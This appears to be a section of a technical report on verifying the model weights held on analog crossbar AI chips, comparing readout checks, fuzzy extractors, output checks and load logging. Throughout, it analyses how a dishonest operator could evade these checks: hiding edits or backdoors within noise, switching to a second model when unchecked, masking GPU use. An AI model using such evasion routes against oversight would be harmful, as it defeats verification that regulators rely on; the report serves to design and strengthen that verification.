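The verifier first measures this error on segments of their own training run, then multiplies the largest value by a safety margin. For a crossbar, the verifier could write known weights to a random sample of chips and read them back at the same age and temperature as the chips under inspection.

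Repeating the measurement can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this point about AI workflows whose outputs vary. Its procedure reruns a step several times and accepts the original result if the median difference is within the threshold.

The reference could also be an earlier readout. If the Verifier reads a chip soon after its owner loads the model, later readouts will contain the same programming errors, so these will cancel out in the comparison and leave only noise, drift and wear. The errors also identify that particular write, because rewriting the chip, even with the same model, would put each device at a slightly different conductance and sharply increase the distance between readouts. An honest rewrite to correct drift would have the same effect, so the owner would have to report it. The comparison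 can't show that the first readout matched the declared model.

A Verifier can even run an approximate comparison without keeping the full reference. Ge, Arce and Di Crescenzo (2006), in *Approximate Message Authentication Codes for N-ary Alphabets*, compress a long message into a short tag, in such a way that similar messages tend to get similar tags:

1. A secret key determines how to shuffle the message's symbols and which random number to add to each.
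2. The method arranges the results in columns.
3. The most common symbol in each column becomes one symbol of the tag.
4. The receiver computes a new tag from the message that arrived and counts how many symbols differ.

With a tag of 256 symbols, each symbol would summarize 16,384 of HERMES's weights. An unrelated model would change nearly the whole tag. Two or three wrong levels in a column would rarely change its most common value, so an unaltered chip would pass, but a chip with a handful of edited weights would pass too.

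### Who has to see the weights?

The methods differ in what the Verifier has to store and how much that record reveals.

| Method | What the Verifier keeps | Reference weights needed during the check? | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider levels or error-correcting code | Hash | No | Almost nothing, unless someone can guess the file |
| Secure sketch | Hash and sketch | No | At most as many bits as the sketch contains |
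| Approximate tag | Tag and secret key | No, only when making the tag | A coarse summary |
| Tolerance test | Reference weights, or a hash of them | Yes | Everything, if the Verifier keeps the weights |

With every method, some piece of equipment must handle the readout, which is itself a nearly complete copy of the model, so confidentiality depends mainly on that equipment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses a similar problem for customers of proprietary AI services. The customer repeats parts of the calculation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), using hashes to check that the recorded data is intact and a numerical tolerance to check the results. A TEE could likewise check the reference weights against the declared hash, then compare the crossbar's readout with them.

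A secure sketch keeps the weights private only if they are hard to guess. If the Prover has lightly modified a public model, an observer already knows most of the weights, and the sketch may reveal much of the rest. Several sketches of slightly different readouts could also reveal more than a single sketch would. Panja, Jiang and Safavi-Naini (2024), in *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources*, built fuzzy extractors that remain secure when reused. They assume that random samples of the data are hard to predict even for someone who has seen other parts of it, which may not be true of trained weights.

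Someone might also tamper with the helper data. Dodis and colleagues leave such attacks to later work, and *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Extractor* (2008) notes that ordinary fuzzy extractors give no guarantee against an active attacker. Panja and colleagues add an authentication code that reveals changes to the helper data. A Verifier may find it simpler to keep a copy of the sketch and check the recovered weights against the declared hash.

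The Verifier has to keep the approximate tag's key secret from the Prover, who could otherwise look for changes that leave the tag unaltered. But making the tag requires both the key and the weights, so this step would also need a TEE or other equipment that both sides trust.

### What could a dishonest Prover hide?

A sketch that corrects 700 errors will correct them whether they come from noise or from the Prover's edits. Noise on an honestly programmed chip would cause about 580 errors, so the Prover could make about 120 edits that the sketch would also correct. A Prover who wrote the chip more accurately than usual would cause fewer noise errors and could make nearly 700 edits.

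Each of these edits could change a weight by a large amount. In the standard Gray code, the second-lowest of the 15 levels differs from the highest by a single bit, so one permitted error could turn a strongly negative weight into the largest positive one. The Verifier should therefore also check how far each corrected weight is from the original reading.

An error-correcting code offers little protection without a hash. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the true value is again 0, but seven of the 12 readings are 5 and the other five are 3. The decoder finds no faults, because a stored value of 4 would explain every reading to within 1. Similarly, a Prover who controls the writing can store a different model with valid redundancy, but a hash of the declared levels would catch this.

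A tolerance test leaves the Prover room to change a few weights by a lot or many weights by a little. If the Verifier sets the limit 10% above the expected distance of 6,144 counts, the Prover could change about 3,200 weights by 50 counts each and still pass. A second limit on the error of any single weight would catch changes that large, but it would miss smaller changes spread over more weights.

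Small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose an output depends on 256 weights with equal inputs, and the Prover raises every weight by 1 count. The output rises by 256 times the effect of one count. Random errors of 3 counts partly cancel, so they typically shift the output by only 3 × √256 = 48 times that effect. The deliberate change shifts the output over five times as much, even though it moves each weight by only a third of the usual error. It would also increase the total distance from the reference by only about 0.02 counts, too little for a verifier to detect with any realistic limit on that distance.

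Wide levels leave the same gap. With nine levels, a weight could be almost 20 counts off and still round to the correct level. But analog multiplication uses the actual conductance, not the rounded value, so the Verifier could get an exact hash match while the chip runs a slightly different model.

### Evidence from quantized language models

The most relevant measurements come from digital models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies quantized language models, which store weights in fewer bits. A developer may sign the full-precision file, but many people run a smaller version that someone else made from it, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The person who made the smaller version could sign it, but a dishonest person could sign an altered file just as easily. To confirm that the smaller file is faithful, a Verifier has to repeat the conversion and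 get identical bits.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a common format for quantized models. Two of the repositories had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 included enough information about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. None of the 198 fully documented the software environment, although the source weights and calibration data were available in principle for 148.

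Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Only one matched when they used just the published information. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven matched bit for bit on a standard type of processor. One setting controls whether the computer rounds between a multiplication and the addition that follows it, and the other specifies how many bits to use for each part of the model.

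If a Verifier doesn't know the settings, someone can hide tampering within the differences between honest conversions. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, they could alter about 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, or some two million, without exceeding those differences. This figure assumes minimal changes spread at random. It would be higher if the Verifier had to allow for more kinds of computer, and it fell to about 200,000 weights when the Verifier knew which two environments to compare.

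A targeted attack needed much less change. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the row of numbers that represents one token (a word or part of a word), and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every alteration was below their detection threshold, and the attack worked on two of the three prompts. They conclude that verifiers should require exact reproduction instead of relying on statistics. A single compiler setting made conversions identical on the platforms in their main test, with almost no loss of quality.

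Part of this remedy would work for analog chips. Before programming a crossbar, software converts the declared file into target conductances, using scale factors, an encoding scheme and sometimes a transformation like Karfakis and Gupta's. If the Prover records all these settings, the Verifier can repeat the conversion and confirm the targets exactly. But no setting will make two chips hold identical conductances, or keep one chip's conductances the same from day to day.

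The space for hidden edits is probably larger on a crossbar than in the digital comparison. In that comparison, a change of software environment altered about 0.2% of the weights and left the rest identical, so most edits would show up as differences. On a crossbar, almost every weight differs a little from its target, so a difference alone wouldn't reveal an edit. The 0.2% figure doesn't carry over to crossbars, because it depends on how one program rounds numbers.

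Checking only a sample of weights makes sparse edits even harder to find. If m of N weights have changed, a random sample of k weights includes at least one of them with a probability of roughly

1 − e^(−km/N)

The Verifier would need to sample about 126,000 weights on HERMES to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 edited weights. It would then still have to distinguish the edit from an honest error. Liu and Tsai favor checking the whole file for this reason, and doing the same on a crossbar seems reasonable because readout is fast.

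### Identifying a model versus proving that nothing changed

Noise hardly affects a verifier's ability to identify which of several known models a chip holds, because small differences across millions of weights add up to clear evidence. But noise makes it very difficult to prove the model's integrity, which requires showing that nobody has altered it in any way.

Suppose the Verifier has two candidates, A and B, and calculates

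score = (Ŵ − W_A) · (W_B − W_A) / ‖W_B − W_A‖

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The expected score is 0 if the chip holds A and ‖W_B − W_A‖ if it holds B. If the two models typically differ by 0.1 counts per weight, these values are 0.1 × √4,194,304 ≈ 205 counts apart. With independent errors of 3 counts per weight, the score also has a typical error of 3 counts, so the gap between the two outcomes is 68 times the typical error. Real errors are partly shared between devices, which would reduce this ratio, but the margin is large.

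This test works because the Verifier knows what difference to look for. The Verifier lacks that knowledge when a Prover makes secret edits, because the Prover can choose from an enormous number of possible changes and the Verifier has no second candidate to compare.

Watermarks also help with identification but not integrity. Rahman and Burleson suggest spreading their watermark columns among the ordinary ones and making them look like the rest, so that a thief can't find and remove them. But an owner could keep the watermark columns intact and rewrite everything else.

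How much this matters depends on the rule. Identification may be enough to catch a Prover who swaps an approved model for another known one, but it can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, because a few small edits might create one. An integrity check has limits too, since the declared model may itself be harmful. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research in which a full-precision model misbehaved only after an honest quantization. An attacker might likewise be able to prepare a model that misbehaves only after conversion to a crossbar's levels.

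A Verifier needs exact bits at some stage to prove integrity. One option is to store one bit per device, if the chip also restores each result to an exact digital value before using it. Another is to log the weights as they are loaded, which can record exactly what the Prover sent to the crossbar, but not whether the conductances changed afterwards.

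## Can a verifier test what the chip computes instead of reading its weights?

A verifier can test a chip's calculations without reading its weights. These tests are good at catching a substituted model but poor at catching small edits, for much the same reason that tolerance tests on a readout are. One kind sends secret random inputs to a single crossbar and checks the products. The other kind reruns some of the model's ordinary work on trusted hardware and compares the results. Nobody appears to have used either kind to verify an analog chip, so the evidence comes from digital chips, simulated analog noise and calculation.

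### Sending random vectors to a crossbar

The first test works like this:

1. Trusted equipment that holds the reference weights W picks some random input vectors x and computes the products Wx.
2. The Verifier keeps the inputs and products secret until the inspection.
3. The Verifier sends each x to the crossbar and records the output y.
4. The Verifier compares y with Wx.

The inputs must stay secret because a Prover who knew them could alter the weights without changing the answers. If each output depends on 256 weights and the Prover knows the Verifier's ten inputs, the Prover can change those weights in 246 independent ways without changing any of the ten products. Ten inputs also reveal little about the model, since they give only ten equations for 256 unknown weights. The Verifier doesn't need the weights after the first step.

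Engineers already use test inputs for other purposes. Büchel and colleagues use them to program crossbars, and Karfakis and Gupta assume that a PCM chip uses them to measure how far its outputs have drifted. A chip might therefore need little extra circuitry for this test.

How large a difference should the Verifier expect? Take one output that depends on n weights, and let each input be +1 or −1 at random. For weight i, let e_i be the honest error and d_i the Prover's secret change. Let r be the momentary noise in the output. The difference between the chip's answer and the correct product is then

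y − Σ_i w_i x_i = Σ_i (e_i + d_i) x_i + r

Because the signs of the inputs are random, the products of different weights' errors cancel on average. If the honest errors have a typical size of σ_w and the momentary noise has a typical size of σ_r, the expected squared difference is

n σ_w² + Σ_i d_i² + σ_r²

Suppose an output has 256 weights, each with a typical error of 3 counts, and the momentary noise is 20 counts. An honest chip's typical difference is then √(256 × 9 + 400) = 52 counts.

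| Change to the weights of one output | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| None | 52 counts |
| One weight changed by 10 counts | 53 counts |
| Every weight raised by 1 count | 54 counts |
| One weight changed by 50 counts | 72 counts |
| All weights replaced, typically 40 counts away | 642 counts |

One probe is enough to expose the replaced weights. The smaller changes need more probes, each with a different input. Repeating the same input 100 times would cut the momentary noise from 20 counts to 2, but the typical difference would fall only from 52 to 48, because the programming errors stay the same.

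With K different probes, the Verifier can estimate the average squared difference with a relative error of about √(2/K). Changing one weight by 50 counts raises that average by 92%, which 50 probes would show clearly. Changing one weight by 10 counts raises it by 3.7%, and the Verifier would need about 13,000 probes to distinguish this from chance. Those probes would take 7 milliseconds at HERMES's speed.

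More probes don't solve the problem, however, because some unedited outputs happen to have worse programming errors than others. This variation changes the squared difference by about 200, twice as much as the 10-count edit does. The Verifier would need an earlier measurement of the same chip to distinguish an edit from programming errors. Anyone with more than 256 suitable probes can also recover the weights by least squares, so a test with that many probes would no longer avoid reading the weights.

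Random inputs are also bad at detecting coordinated changes. If the Prover raises all 256 weights by 1 count, the effects largely cancel with random inputs, and the output typically shifts by only 16 counts. It would shift by 256 counts if every input were +1. The Verifier should therefore use other probes alongside random ones, including inputs recorded while the model was doing real work.

The expected answers also have to allow for how the chip converts its inputs and outputs. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies programming noise and converter noise as the main sources of error in analog multiplication. With the 4-bit ADCs in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, one converter step is about half the size of a typical output, so rounding alone adds an error of about 14%.

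Drift also shrinks the outputs, and the Verifier has to correct for this before comparing them. If the Prover is allowed to choose a separate correction for each array, it can hide a change in the scale of an array's weights. Karfakis and Gupta found that the corrections for arrays in one layer of an ordinary model differed by up to 22%. With their transformed weights, the median difference was below 1%, so a Verifier could reasonably require one correction per layer.

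### Checking tokens with a shared random seed

The second kind of test checks the model's normal output. Even on digital chips, an exact comparison often fails, because different hardware adds numbers in different orders and rounds them differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely next token. The paper presents a comparison that tolerates such differences.

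A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To vary the text, common software adds a random number g_i to each logit ℓ_i and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. The random numbers come from a seed, so two computers with the same seed produce the same ones. If the provider shares its seed, the Verifier can predict nearly every token. The Verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than writing the answer from scratch, and scores each token:

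score = z(the Verifier's choice) − z(the provider's choice)

Suppose the Verifier calculates totals of 2.3, 2.2 and 0.1 for three tokens. If the provider chose the first token, the score is 0. If it chose the second, the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it chose the third, the score is 2.2, which would be much more suspicious. The Verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

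Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using two types of Nvidia GPU. In their tests, over 98% of the tokens from honest providers matched exactly. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a wrongly configured model scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hardest of the three models was Qwen3-30B-A3B:

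| Undeclared change | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Working memory (the KV cache) cut to 8 bits | 0.9218 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.7688 |

The AUC for 4-bit weights slightly overstates the test's performance, because it includes every false-alarm rate. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and reached 1 with 1,000.

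The shared seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how likely the provider's tokens are under the declared model, but a provider running a quantized model can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks right. With a fixed seed, usually only one token is correct, so adjusting the temperature this way doesn't work.

### Checking activations

Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, carry more information than tokens. Two models can choose the same token even when their activations differ. The second method in *DiFR* compresses the activations into a short fingerprint. If a is a list of thousands of activations, the provider multiplies it by a random matrix P with only a few rows:

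f = P a

The Verifier applies the same random projection P to the activations from its own rerun, â, and measures the distance ‖P a − P â‖. Such projections roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers can replace thousands. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997.

This method doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to record the fingerprints as it runs the model. The fingerprints also don't show where the text came from. A provider could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where confidence matters most.

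In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared activations across more varied hardware. Their system lets strangers rent out computers to run language models, and other participants check the work. Each computer commits to its activations with a hash before it is told which ones will be checked. The checkers already have the full answer, so they can process it in one pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that this costs about 1% as much as generating the answer.

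Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. Wang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 and compared the exponents and mantissas separately. They then repeated the comparison with a quantized copy of the model on the Nvidia chip. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for about 1,024 activations.

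| Measure | Same model, different chips | Quantized copy | Limit for full check | Limit for spot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents that differ | 2.9% | 16.6% | Below 5% | Below 8% |
| Small differences, where exponents match | 81% | 24% | Above 80% | Above 75% |
| Average difference | 0.003 | −0.019 | Within ±0.01 | Within ±0.02 |

The quantized copy clearly fails the first two limits. The honest chips pass narrowly, and in a smaller sample of 64 activations their share of small differences was 79%, below the 80% limit. These limits leave very little room for a third, noisier type of chip.

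### When an honest chip looks like a quantized model

An analog chip is much noisier. HERMES's weight errors are about as large as those from rounding to 3 or 4 bits, so a test that reliably catches 4-bit models would probably also reject a crossbar running the declared model. If the Verifier loosened the threshold to let the crossbar pass, a Prover could run an undeclared 4-bit model on a GPU and pass too.

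The same problem already occurs on digital hardware. In *DiFR*'s tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest software package had an average token score of 0.06, while a model with 4-bit weights averaged 0.05. Both averages exclude the few tokens that the Verifier's settings ruled out completely. Karvonen and colleagues removed that package from their main honest baseline for this model, reported its results separately, and left users to decide which differences are acceptable. On an analog chip, a Verifier can't avoid that decision by choosing other software.

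The type of error may help a Verifier even when the size of the error does not. Aktukmak and Roberts point out that rounding in a digital format is deterministic, while a crossbar's errors are random. A Verifier could calculate the exact errors that a common quantization method would cause and check whether the chip's errors follow that pattern. This is the same idea as testing which of two known models a chip holds. However, a Prover could evade the test by using an unusual quantization method or adding its own noise.

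### Language models under simulated analog noise

Simulations give some idea of how much an honest analog chip would differ from its digital reference. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) added noise based on programming errors measured on HERMES to the weights of two language models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Karfakis and Gupta (November 2026) simulated their method, which requires no retraining, on models up to the size of Phi-4.

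| Model | Simulated hardware | Digital score | Unmodified model with noise | Adapted model with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | PCM, programming noise | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% (retrained) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PCM, programming noise | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% (retrained) |
| Phi-4 | RRAM after one day, 6-bit ADCs | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% (transformed) |

The first two rows are averages over nine tests and the last is an average over four, so the last row's scores can't be compared with the others. The retrained models also had their inputs and outputs rounded to 8 bits, while the unmodified models did not.

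To make the models more tolerant of noise, Büchel and colleagues trained them on 20 billion tokens of text that the original models had generated. During training, they added noise to the weights and limited how large the weights could get. The retrained Phi-3-mini scored 66.2% with analog noise and 66.6% when its weights were rounded to 4 bits instead. This is direct evidence, though from simulation, that analog noise and 4-bit quantization do similar damage.

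The results also varied from one simulated chip to another. Over ten random draws of the noise, the unmodified Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5% on a test of school mathematics, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. After retraining, it averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Retrained models might be easier to verify, because chips running the declared model would behave more alike. The Prover would have to declare the retrained weights, since they differ from the originals.

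Noise also affected safety. In one test, the digital Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts, but only 73% on average with noise. The retrained version refused 81.5% without noise and 80.7% with it. A model that passes a safety evaluation on a GPU may behave differently on a crossbar, even if its owner has done nothing wrong, so evaluators should test it on the analog chip too.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the chip represents each layer. They subtract the average input μ, leaving x′ = x − μ, and rotate the weights and inputs with matrices R_out and R_in:

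W x = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ)(R_in x′) + W μ

The crossbar stores the rotated weights in the first pair of brackets. Digital circuits handle the other steps, including undoing the output rotation and adding W μ. Rotation helps because it spreads out large weights. In two dimensions, for example, it can turn weights of 1 and 0 into 0.71 and 0.71. Because the largest weight is now smaller, the chip can use more of its conductance range for ordinary weights, and a given conductance error causes a smaller error in the weight.

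For Phi-4, the method raised the score from 27.0%, close to guessing, to 72.2%. The simulated arrays had 512 rows and columns, and the weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits. A Verifier who sends probes directly to such an array has to check the outputs against the rotated weights, but one who tests the whole layer can use the original weights because the digital circuits undo the rotation.

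Other models lose more. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.0% on a reasoning task under analog noise. Training small add-on matrices raised the score to 70.7%, about 15 points below the digital version's. The Verifier's reference would have to include these matrices, because the chip's outputs depend on them.

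### Building a reference that includes the noise

Benchmark scores are too coarse to verify a model, since many different models could score 72%. The Verifier needs to know how far an honest chip's tokens or activations depart from the digital reference. It could set a threshold for acceptable departure by experiment, as with a tolerance test on a readout, by running the declared model on trusted analog chips of the same type and age and computing their *DiFR* scores.

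Simulating the chips would be cheaper but less reliable. When Karfakis and Gupta tried to reproduce the noise in *Analog Foundation Models*, Phi-3-mini scored 77.9% on four tests, compared with the published 76.5%. They had to make the programming noise 10% stronger to match the published result. Two teams of specialists differed by this much when modeling the same chip, so a Verifier shouldn't set a threshold from a simulation alone.

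A noisier reference also means that the Verifier has to check more tokens. If individual scores have a standard deviation of s, and the average scores of honest and dishonest chips differ by g, then catching 90% of dishonest chips with 1% false alarms takes roughly

(3.6 s / g)² tokens

In *DiFR*'s tests, 4-bit weights gave an average score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.26, while most honest setups averaged close to zero. By the formula, the Verifier needs about 350 tokens to detect this difference, in line with the measured results. If honest analog chips also averaged 0.05 and a dishonest one averaged 0.06, the Verifier would need about 8,800 tokens. If honest chips' averages differed by 0.01, no number of tokens would be enough.

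Checking one layer at a time would keep the noise of earlier layers out of the comparison. *VeriLLM* similarly has each checker recalculate only one group of layers, starting from the recorded activations that entered it. On a crossbar, a layer's recorded input and output would be a probe, and the formula for random vectors would give its expected error if the inputs were suitably scaled. The Prover can't recognize such a probe as a test while the model is running, which is an advantage over a random vector. But the chip would have to record the activations securely, and they could reveal private information about users' prompts.

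The Verifier should also be suspicious if a supposedly analog chip matches the digital reference almost perfectly, because a GPU probably produced the answers. Karvonen and colleagues flag only outputs that differ more than expected, which makes sense when the reference is the most accurate version of the model. A careful Prover could add artificial noise to hide its use of a GPU.

### What can an output check miss?

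An output check can establish that the declared model, or one that behaves very much like it, produced the outputs the Verifier examined. This could be enough to catch a Prover who replaces an approved model with a different one. The check provides much less evidence about the rest of the chip or about inputs the Verifier never saw.

Rare behavior is easy to miss. In one of *DiFR*'s tests, a simulated bug affected 1% of tokens by choosing at random between the two most likely options, regardless of their probabilities. The average score didn't reliably detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A calculation using only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which would have been affected. A backdoor might affect far fewer. If it changes five answers in a month and the Verifier reruns a random 1% of all answers, the Verifier has about a 5% chance of rerunning any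 of the five.

Some arrays may play no part in the outputs. The image-recognition network on HERMES left 24 of the chip's 64 cores unused, so its outputs would have been the same whatever those cores held. Even arrays that belong to the declared model can be idle during a test. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, so a few hundred tokens may barely use some of them. Random-vector probes could cover every array, but only if the Verifier can address each one without relying on the Prover's map of the chip.

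The Prover could store a second model in the spare arrays, running the declared model whenever it expected a check and the second model the rest of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which a provider runs the correct model only for requests at a temperature of zero, the easiest kind to check. *VeriLLM* counters this by making checks look the same as ordinary requests. For an analog system, the Verifier would also need a complete record of inputs and outputs, so that the Prover couldn't leave the second model's work out of the sample. Keeping that record gets harder when a system has many chips, like the 16-chip cluster that Feng and colleagues built.

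The Verifier also can't tell from the answers alone whether the crossbar computed them. As with a readout, a Prover could produce them from a digital copy of the declared model, unless the Verifier controlled the connection to the chip or the chip signed its outputs.

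## Is there always a digital copy of the weights to check?

There isn't always a digital copy. One exists whenever someone trains a model on ordinary hardware and then writes it to a crossbar. A model trained inside the array may never have one, because its weights start out as conductances and become digital only if someone reads them out. Some chips combine fixed weights loaded from a file with small added matrices that change on the chip. A Verifier then has an exact reference for most of the model, but perhaps not for the added matrices.

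### Logging the weights as they are loaded

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, trained image-recognition networks digitally and transferred them to PCM devices with no appreciable loss of accuracy. In a transfer like this, every weight reaches the chip as a digital number before it becomes a conductance. Load-time logging would record the weights at that moment. The design below is an inference that combines signed hashes with the circuits that chips already use for programming:

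1. Trusted control logic on the chip hashes the file as it arrives.
2. It converts the weights into target conductances and records the settings, so that the Verifier can repeat the conversion.
3. It programs the array by program-and-verify.
4. It reads the array and calculates the distance between the readout and the targets.
5. It signs a record of the hash, the settings, the distance, the time and the chip's serial number.

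The Verifier then compares hashes, as it would for a GPU, and an honest Prover passes no matter how noisy the devices are. The distance shows whether the write worked. On HERMES, with typical errors of 3 counts, the distance should again be close to 6,144 counts, so 20,000 would suggest a faulty array or an interrupted write.

The control logic has to be trustworthy, because otherwise it could hash one file and program the crossbar with another. Shavit's scheme also depends on its firmware being trustworthy.

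### Detecting later changes

A load record covers only the moment of loading. The owner could load the approved model, collect the signed record, and then use the same circuits to write something else. A later readout could miss small edits. The rules also can't forbid rewriting, because an honest owner may need to correct drift.

The chip's control logic could instead count every programming pulse and sign the total. An unchanged total would then mean that nobody has used that logic to reprogram the array. For a chip that runs a fixed model, one counter per array is enough, which comes to 64 counters on HERMES. A refresh that reprograms the same weights would raise the count and produce a new load record with the same hash.

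Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, propose something similar for neuromorphic chips, whose designs imitate features of the brain. Many of these chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight. A log would then report the Weight-Change Ratio:

ratio = weights changed during a period / total number of weights

A low, steady ratio indicates a mostly frozen model, and a sudden rise indicates learning or possible tampering. The log doesn't reveal the weights themselves. The ratio is also better for detecting learning than a few edits. Changing 100 of HERMES's 4,194,304 weights gives a ratio of about 0.00002, which is easy to overlook if the chip also refreshes its weights occasionally. An integrity check would need exact counts and preferably the location of each change.

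The log also needs a rule for what counts as a programming pulse. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained RRAM arrays with pulses below 1 V, each of which slightly lowered a device's conductance. A log that counted only pulses above 1 V would have missed the entire training run. One of their chips used pulses of just 0.62 V, close to the 0.6 V at which Diware and colleagues simulated ordinary reads with a different device model. A safer chip would log every pulse outside its normal input range, or physically prevent such pulses after loading. It would also need tamper protection, because someone with access to the wires could apply pulses without using the logged circuits.

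### Adding small matrices to a fixed model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, teaches a model a new task without changing its original weights. It adds two thin matrices, A and B, beside a layer's weight matrix W:

y = W x + (α/r) B A x

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α sets the strength of the addition. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

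Some designs, such as CHIPSMORE, keep A and B in digital memory, where a Verifier can hash them. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (October 2026), Li, Wu and Chen put the main computation with A and B on analog arrays as well. They simulated the method on language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, placing only some of each model's layers on the arrays. The chip writes W only once, so load-time logging would record it. But A and B change throughout training, and their current values exist only as conductances.

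The digital circuits do keep a related set of numbers. Many updates are smaller than the change one pulse makes, so an accumulator, R, saves them until they add up to a whole pulse. For each weight, with Δw as the size of one conductance step, the chip does the following:

1. Add the new update to R.
2. Divide R by Δw and drop the fraction, which gives the number of pulses P.
3. Send P pulses to the device and subtract P × Δw from R.

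Suppose the step is 0.02 and updates of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.009 arrive. After the third, R is 0.024, so the chip sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.004. When Li, Wu and Chen discarded the remainders in one noisy simulation of Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, fell from 43.6 to 28.7.

R holds leftovers and not the matrices, so hashing it wouldn't identify the model. The pulse counts are more useful. If the chip logged them, a Verifier could add them up:

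nominal weight = starting weight + Δw × (sum of all P)

This is the intended weight. The actual weight will differ because pulses vary in strength and their errors accumulate. If each pulse has an independent random error of half a step, 100 pulses leave a typical error of 5 steps. If pulses are also consistently 10% too strong, 100 pulses in one direction add another 10 steps. The Verifier can therefore use the log as a reference for a tolerance test, but the tolerance has to grow as training continues. The owner could instead read A and B after training, which is quick for such small matrices, and declare the readout.

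A and B should be checked even though they are small. In one of Li, Wu and Chen's simulations, adaptation raised Llama-3.2-1B's F1 score on a question-answering test from 9.1 to 24.4, but a hash of W would have been the same before and after.

### How a crossbar learns

Training inside the array repeats three steps. The forward pass is the usual multiplication of the inputs x by the weights. In the backward pass, the errors in the outputs travel through the array in the opposite direction, which gives an error δ for each layer. In the update, the weight that links input i to output j changes by

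α x_i δ_j

where α is now the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights.

A crossbar can make all these changes at once without calculating each one. The chip sends random pulses along row i with a probability proportional to x_i, and along column j with a probability proportional to δ_j. A device changes only when pulses arrive on its row and column at the same time. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2 and there are ten time slots. The chance that both pulses arrive in a given slot is 0.1, so the weight moves by one step on average. But it has a 35% chance of not moving at all, a 39% chance of moving one step and a 26% chance of moving further.

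Coarse conductance levels make this randomness more harmful. In their 2025 paper on devices with few levels, Li and colleagues show that the random errors average to zero but their variance grows with step size. With 20 levels or fewer, an established analog training method failed to train a small digit-recognition network. Upward and downward pulses also differ in strength. If an upward pulse adds 0.10 and a downward pulse removes 0.12, applying equal numbers of each lowers the weight, even though the intended changes cancel out.

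Their remedy spreads each weight matrix over several arrays, or tiles:

W = W₀ + γ W₁ + γ² W₂ + …

The factor γ is less than 1, so each tile makes finer adjustments than the one before. If γ is 0.1, tiles that hold 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 represent a weight of 0.5 + 0.04 − 0.003 = 0.537. The finest tile learns directly from the training examples while the others stay fixed. After many updates, the finest tile's values determine the pulses sent to the next coarser tile, and the process continues up to W₀. The chip doesn't check the result of any pulse.

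Li and colleagues simulated this on an image-recognition network with its later layers on analog arrays. The test has 100 image classes, so random guessing would score 1%.

| Training method | Accuracy with 4 levels | Accuracy with 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka v2, an earlier analog method | 11.28% | 65.17% |
| Residual learning, 4 tiles | 63.26% | 68.11% |
| Residual learning, 8 tiles | 69.63% | 72.20% |
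| Mixed precision, with digital updates | 70.25% | 73.16% |

Eight tiles nearly match the method that calculates its updates digitally, and they need far less digital memory. For an array with 512 rows and 512 columns, the chip has to hold only 1,024 digital numbers, the inputs and errors of the current example, while the array holds 262,144 weights. This is bad for verification, because the chip never holds a digital copy of the weights to check.

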